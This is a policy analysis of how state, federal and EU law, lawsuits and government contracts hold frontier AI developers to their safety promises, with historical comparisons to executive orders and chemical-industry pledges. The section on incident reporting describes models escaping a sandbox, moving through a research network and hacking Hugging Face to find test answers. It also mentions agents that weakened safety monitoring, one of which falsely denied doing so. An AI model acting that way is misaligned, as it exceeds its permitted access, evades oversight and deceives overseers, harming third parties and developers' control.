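SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company must therefore keep a framework, but it can change what the framework promises. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Anthropic replaced its promise about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law would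 have prevented that.

It is unclear whether California could fine Anthropic or OpenAI for breaking their older frameworks, which go further than the separate documents they wrote to comply with the law. The law's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, seems broad enough to cover both. A separate clause bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly claimed to use a safeguard that it did not use might violate that clause even if neither document mentioned the safeguard.

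### Employees who report a danger

Outsiders usually can't see whether a company followed its framework, so enforcement may depend on employees. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response.

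The protection is fairly strong in court. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while training models may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but their position is weaker if they report something dangerous that isn't illegal.

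### The Hugging Face break-in and the limits of incident reporting

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was an early test of this duty. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. They found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for them, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days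 before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the law's threshold. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody is known to have suffered any of these.

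The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The law excludes such deception only when it occurs in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion did not cover it, although KQED wrote that it did. The state would still have needed evidence that the models deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe more likely.

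In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. These cases look closer to this definition, since one of the agents falsely denied what it had done. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the cases to the state. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the reports, without company names.

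Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 after an unusual intervention by eight of California's members of Congress. Wiener later wrote SB 53, a narrower law. In July he told KQED that he still considered it a strong law, but by September, according to Pho, he was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

### What California has enforced so far

Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. But a company could easily decide that launching a model a week earlier was worth $1 million.

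California Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability program in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that he served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, the day company leaders signed the accord in Washington.

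California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53, and no missed filing has become public. The subpoena shows that the state can demand information about an incident that a company had no duty to report. But it is weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because the attorney general can also investigate violations of other California laws.

### New York's shorter deadline and wider powers

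New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

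The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the thresholds for computation and revenue. It differs mainly in its deadlines and the state's powers.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
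| Registration | None | File a statement of owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | No section on them |
| Power to write further rules | Officials can accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports | An office can write rules for the whole law and consider extra reporting duties |

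The registration statement identifies the company and its owners but does not assess its models, so registration is not a safety license. Still, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing the statement, and failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Covered companies must also share the cost of running the program.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because the state defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. However, New York's new office could require companies to report more without another statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power.

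New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). No company can miss the registration deadline until January 1.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit. The accord's signers promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but Illinois will make auditing a legal duty. The audit and framework requirements start on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and other parts of the law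 start a year earlier.

### How a state could enforce a federal guideline

California and New York both let a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports if state officials find it at least as strict as the state's own. The standard can be a guidance document with no legal force, but once a developer chooses it, failing to meet it violates state law.

A federal agency without power to regulate AI companies could therefore write a voluntary standard, and states could enforce it with penalties. The federal government would first have to publish a suitable standard. The testing framework of August 2026 does not meet this requirement because it is unpublished.

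SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a testing agreement with CAISI counted as a contract and required a company to keep a finding secret, the company might argue that it could not report the finding to California.

### The European Union's voluntary code and binding law

European Union lawmakers put the main duties in a statute, the AI Act, and used a voluntary document to help companies meet them. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when they know they are developing one. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, or dangers large enough to affect society as a whole.

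The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A company that signs the code can cite it when officials ask how it complies. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. It can choose its methods more freely but has less certainty that officials will accept them.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline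 for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Its AI Office collected information and held technical discussions with developers about improving their risk assessments. The Commission says most of the relevant companies signed the code and are implementing it. That suggests the Act affected conduct before any penalty was available. However, the Commission has an interest in reporting progress, and many of the signers already had safety frameworks.

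The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

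The power to order a change may matter more than the power to fine. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't let officials reject a weak framework or order the company to add a safeguard. The European Commission can require a safeguard even if the company never promised it.

The European Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. No fine or order against a frontier developer under these powers appears to have become public in the four months since, which is a short time for a complex investigation.

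### The December 2025 order against state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

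The order could not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and so can a regulation that an agency issues under such a statute, but an order that only instructs federal officials cannot. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress limited what states could do. Congress had recently declined to do this for AI when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

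Trump therefore told his officials to work on the states indirectly, through lawsuits, federal money and a new request to Congress.

According to JD Supra, a lawsuit can change something only if the Commerce Department first refers a state law to the Justice Department, which must then sue and persuade a court to block the law. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memorandum, announced the team that would bring the cases. Commerce was due to publish its list of "onerous" state laws by March 11. The order singled out only one, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

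xAI sued Colorado on April 9, and the federal government moved to join the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

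Even if the government won that argument completely, it would do little to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they concern catastrophes and don't require companies to treat any group differently. The government would need another theory, perhaps that the laws burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak. It is not publicly known to have sued over either law. Colorado has also not given up on regulating AI under the pressure. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that in October the state's attorney general was proposing rules on automated decisions and chatbots, and business groups were asking for more time to comply.

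The order also threatened to reduce states' federal broadband funding. Fear of losing the money could lead a state to back down without a court ruling. But Congress controls federal spending, so a state that lost its share could argue that Congress had never authorized the condition. The threat did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, or Illinois, which passed its law the following summer. It may have encouraged New York to soften its bill, though Hochul was also negotiating changes with legislators and wanted a version closer to California's.

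The administration followed with a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) describes as part of the same campaign against state regulation. Congress has not passed a law displacing the state statutes. If it does, SB 53 will no longer apply to anything the federal law preempts, as its own text provides.

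The complaint about 50 different state rules is fairly weak for frontier safety, since New York largely copied California. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three states had effectively created a national standard, because developers will operate the same models across the country. Levi and colleagues, however, saw an emerging patchwork. A company must already track two incident deadlines, a New York registration and an Illinois audit, and a fourth state could add a requirement that conflicts with all of them.

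## Consumer-protection law and government contracts as pressure on companies

California and New York wrote new laws to hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks, but much older laws against deceiving customers can partly do the same. Developers that sell to the government also depend on officials who can choose another supplier.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can apply the ban to claims about AI just as it can to claims about other products. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The commission doesn't have to prove that the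 company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a company advertises that it tests every major model for dangerous abilities before release, and then releases a model without testing it.

| What the commission must prove | Evidence it could use | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The company made the claim to customers | Advertisements, web pages and sales documents | It made the promise to governments, not customers |
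| A reasonable customer would think the claim covered this model | The wording and, if necessary, a survey | The model was a minor update |
| The claim was false | Test records, internal messages and testimony | It did run a test, though a short one |
| The claim was material | The company's use of it to sell the product | People who wanted help with homework did not care about tests for biological weapons |

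The hardest part would probably be proving that the claim was false. Outsiders can't see whether a company skipped a test, so the commission would need the company's records, which it can demand. Materiality is easier to prove, because the commission presumes that an express claim matters to customers unless the company shows otherwise.

The wording of the promise also matters. "We test every major model" describes what a company does now, so it becomes false once the company stops. "We intend to test our future models" may have been honest when the company wrote it, even if the tests never happened. The 2023 White House commitments use "intend" when describing how long they will last, which would give a company that dropped them a similar defense.

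The commission has nevertheless punished broken promises in privacy cases. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order required outside assessments of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

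The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. An AI developer that lied about its testing might therefore pay nothing at first, but it could be legally required for the next two decades to do what it had promised voluntarily. The order would stay in force through several presidencies unless the commission agreed to change it.

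The ban on unfair practices applies even to companies that have made no promises. It covers conduct that is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, if they can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. For example, a developer could face such a claim if its agents exposed people's personal data.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reports that the FTC began investigating AI companies in summer 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that July. The agency confirmed the inquiry on September 30, the day after President Trump praised the industry's self-policing. CBS and ABC reported on the inquiry, but neither described the specific conduct under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of their reports, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer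 Risks* (2026).

On October 14, the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the commission requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission may compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

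The inquiry also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). An outside evaluator's records could help show how much testing a company allowed and what it learned.

On October 26, the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its stock to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny.

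The commission does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law since then. The inquiry has therefore imposed legal duties to hand over documents and testify, but has not led to a ruling on whether a safety promise was deceptive.

It is also unclear which statements trouble the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. He has said that AI systems shouldn't be released if they aren't safe, which suggests he is interested in companies' reassurances about safety. But Walker reported that Ferguson had also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. If he believes that, he might be just as interested in whether companies exaggerate the dangers.

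### Cases brought by states and nonprofits

States can enforce their own consumer-protection laws without the FTC's permission. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT. The complaint relies on the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and Uthmeier is seeking to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. In September, Uthmeier asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

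Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Florida's request was still pending in November. After Florida filed, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, but OpenAI already had reasons to pause, since it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems on the same day Florida made its request. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

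On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing more advanced AI models. The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a court order a company to stop such practices.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful:

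- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that hack other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that harm the health or comfort of the community.

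The claim about hacking looks strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and several companies have disclosed that their agents did so. The claim about developing superintelligence is much harder to win, since no statute bans doing so. The companies will probably point out that California's legislature addressed catastrophic risk in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure instead of a halt. The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practices. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to fighting a practice can count as such a loss, so the nonprofits have an argument.

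Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' warnings as evidence and states that the companies "are not wrong." Unlike a deception case, it doesn't depend on showing that a company lied. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly," and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the complaint.

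### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also put pressure on a company as its customer. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human deciding to. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its Claude models or block a particular use.

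That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

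At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formally made the designation in early March, under a law meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems. The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures.

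Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, but she specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products (Lin, 2026). "If the concern is the integrity of the operational chain of command," the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude," she wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

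On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and, as MeriTalk reported, permanently blocked the designation challenged in her court. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was left arguing that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

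The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the designation under the other statute, was far more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On September 25, the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

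The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. Under Lin's ruling, officials cannot also forbid defense contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

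### Why a contractor might not refuse

If the Pentagon asks one of its AI suppliers for 30 days' access to an unreleased model, the supplier can legally refuse. But the Pentagon can then decline to renew the supplier's contract, end it early under a standard clause, or make access a condition of the next one. Courts would rarely interfere, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice."

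Anthropic might have been able to withstand the loss of its own agreement, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. The wider ban was much more dangerous because many of Anthropic's private customers also work for the Pentagon and would have had to choose between it and Anthropic. The company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

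Lin's ruling limits that wider kind of pressure, but a company may need a lot of time and money to benefit from it. Anthropic waited 27 days for a temporary order and six months for a final ruling, and it still lost in the other court. The ruling also might not help a less outspoken company as much. Anthropic won its free-speech claim because officials had punished its public criticism. A company that quietly refused a testing request and then lost a contract would struggle to prove that anyone had punished it for speaking.

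Officials can have several such powers at once. In October, the administration's AI task force announced what Curi called an industry-wide "mandate" for companies to immediately notify those affected by incidents and fix the damage. The September accord contained no such promise, and no statute lets the task force require this. But the task force's leaders include Ferguson, whose agency was preparing subpoenas for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation. A company might reasonably hesitate to challenge the mandate because these officials have other powers over it.

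### Keeping promises or making fewer of them

The threat of an FTC case gives companies a good reason to make their claims true. A lawyer who expects a subpoena will want to see the test results before approving an advertisement about them, and executives who may have to testify have a personal reason to ask whether the tests took place. Anthropic's warning that the inquiry could change its models' design suggests it took the threat seriously, though companies selling stock have to warn investors about many risks that never occur.

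The same threat also gives companies a reason to say less. A developer that never claims to test its models can't deceive anyone by skipping the tests. The nonprofits' lawsuit strengthens that reason by using candid statements about danger as evidence. A joint promise to be careful can also create legal trouble. Bot Mutiny mentions a CBS report on a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

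These cases don't account for all the vague promises that already exist. Companies were writing "intend" and "work toward" in 2023, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, months before the FTC inquiry began. Companies also can't stop discussing safety altogether, because business customers ask about it, securities law requires public companies to disclose serious risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Companies will most likely make narrower promises and keep more of them. For example, a company might stop promising to test "every model" and instead publish the tests it ran on each one.

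Pentagon contracts have more clearly pushed companies toward making fewer promises. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A company that promises its other customers or the public that nobody will use its models for mass surveillance may therefore have to break that promise or give up defense work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The consequences Anthropic suffered for keeping its two restrictions may discourage competitors from writing similar ones.

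A different defense secretary could use the same purchasing power to require outside testing, and a different FTC chair could drop the inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI without bringing a case. State attorneys general are harder for a president to redirect, because most are elected by voters in their own states. For example, Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI while a Republican president was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

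## How long pledges and executive orders have lasted in other fields

The earliest pledges and executive orders on frontier AI date from 2023, so it is too soon to tell whether they will last for decades. But political scientists have tracked thousands of executive orders going back to the 1930s, and economists have compared chemical plants whose owners adopted a safety pledge with plants whose owners did not.

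### When presidents revoke each other's orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate the risk that an order would end in a given year, and how that risk varied with the order's features and the politics of the time.

Thrower found that executive orders lasted longer if the president who signed them faced an opposing Congress, perhaps because such orders were more moderate. Orders that cited a recent statute also lasted longer, as did those on foreign policy. Presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with.

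*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that extends this work, covers 2,951 orders between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 33 percent of them and substantially amended 11 percent. The average chance of revocation in any one year was 1.1 percent. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the sitting president faced a Congress controlled by the other party, which can hold hostile hearings or cut a program's funding. Orders that cited a recent statute were less likely to be revoked but more likely to be amended, so citing a statute may help keep an order in force without preventing changes to its terms.

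Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, repeated Thrower's analysis and found some errors in the data, such as 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors did not change the results much, but adding or removing control variables could make an effect disappear or reverse. The most reliable finding was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. The estimates for Congress and statutes are less reliable.

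A simple count of revocations can also mislead. In 1986 Ronald Reagan canceled more than 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called them obsolete or inactive, so canceling them changed very little.

Lowande and Poznansky analyzed executive orders from 1937 to 2020 and found that an order had about an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. The chance rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party. Most orders therefore survive a change of party, but many are routine. *Between Two Fires* found that prominent and complex orders were more likely to change.

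Biden's AI order was long and prominent, and its reporting requirement rested on a 1950 statute. Republicans controlled the House when he signed it, which should have helped it last, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order cites no particular statute, and no new president has taken office since.

### A bombing range and a rule about foreign aid

An order is also more likely to survive if its effects are hard to undo. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that directly used or disposed of government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of orders that mainly set policy for the future.

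In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt issued an order setting aside land in Nevada for target practice. Bombing left the land fit for few other purposes, and the government later tested nuclear weapons there and proposed burying nuclear waste in it. A later president could have canceled the order, but the damage to the land would have remained.

The "Mexico City" policy, by contrast, has been reversed repeatedly. Reagan introduced this directive to keep American foreign aid from organizations abroad that provide abortions. Clinton ended it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama ended it again, Trump restored and expanded it, Biden ended it, and Trump restored it in 2025. The policy governs future grants, so a new president can change it quickly, and doing so pleases his supporters, whereas closing an old bombing range would win him few votes.

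A revoked order can leave lasting effects. In 2015 Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order two years later, but the military had already destroyed much of the equipment. In Michigan, for example, soldiers had blown up the vehicles during target practice.

A duty to report future AI training runs resembles the foreign aid rule because officials have to keep enforcing it. Giving network defenders early access to models can have longer-lasting results. If a hospital uses an unreleased model to find and fix a flaw in its software, the fix remains even if the next president ends the program.

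### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In response, the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s.

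Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not limit how much a company could pollute. They required members to reduce waste, for example, but a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

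In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

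Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after the program began. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, so neither analysis showed that the program had helped.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while that of Responsible Care members rose by less than two. Any member could still have cited its own falling emissions as evidence that the program worked.

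King and Lenox suggested that poor performers may have joined to improve their image, and that some members may have made less effort once the program protected them from criticism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also discusses free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation but leaves the work to others. The evidence is limited because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and the statistical models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement.

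Membership was also voluntary, so members might have differed from other companies in ways that affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that influenced a company's decision to join but should not have directly affected pollution at the plant in question. They also found that membership made pollution worse.

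The same two economists reached a more favorable result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, which covered 2,963 plants and found that participation in Responsible Care appeared to improve safety. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the plant's neighbors. AI companies may likewise be more careful to prevent theft of their models than to prevent harms that fall mainly on others.

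### What changed when outsiders checked

The chemical association announced major changes to Responsible Care in 2002. By then, laws and regulations already required 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Starting in 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors, who visited their headquarters and plants. All members had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

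The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress toward them, but they did not set a limit on its emissions. The outside auditors in the 2026 AI accord have a similar job.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) estimates the effect of the new audits by taking the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 and subtracting the change at non-members' plants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or a new national regulation.

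In an early draft, Vidovic and colleagues reported a statistically significant fall in emissions after certification. In the December 2013 draft, they still estimated a fall, but it was no longer statistically significant. In both drafts, members' plants continued to pollute more than non-members' plants. These preliminary results don't justify much confidence that the audits reduced pollution. The study that Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) eventually published used a sample of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010.

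Better evidence for audits comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also requires outside audits. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies that found certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modeled its certification on the same standard, so the different results may reflect which companies took part or how seriously they used the system.

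By 2024, nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities were undergoing outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). Members had reduced their sulfur oxide emissions by 45 percent since 2017, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 percent. The rise may be due to a 14 percent increase in the number of facilities reporting those pollutants. The council did not compare its members with other companies, so its figures can't show whether Responsible Care caused these changes.

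### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

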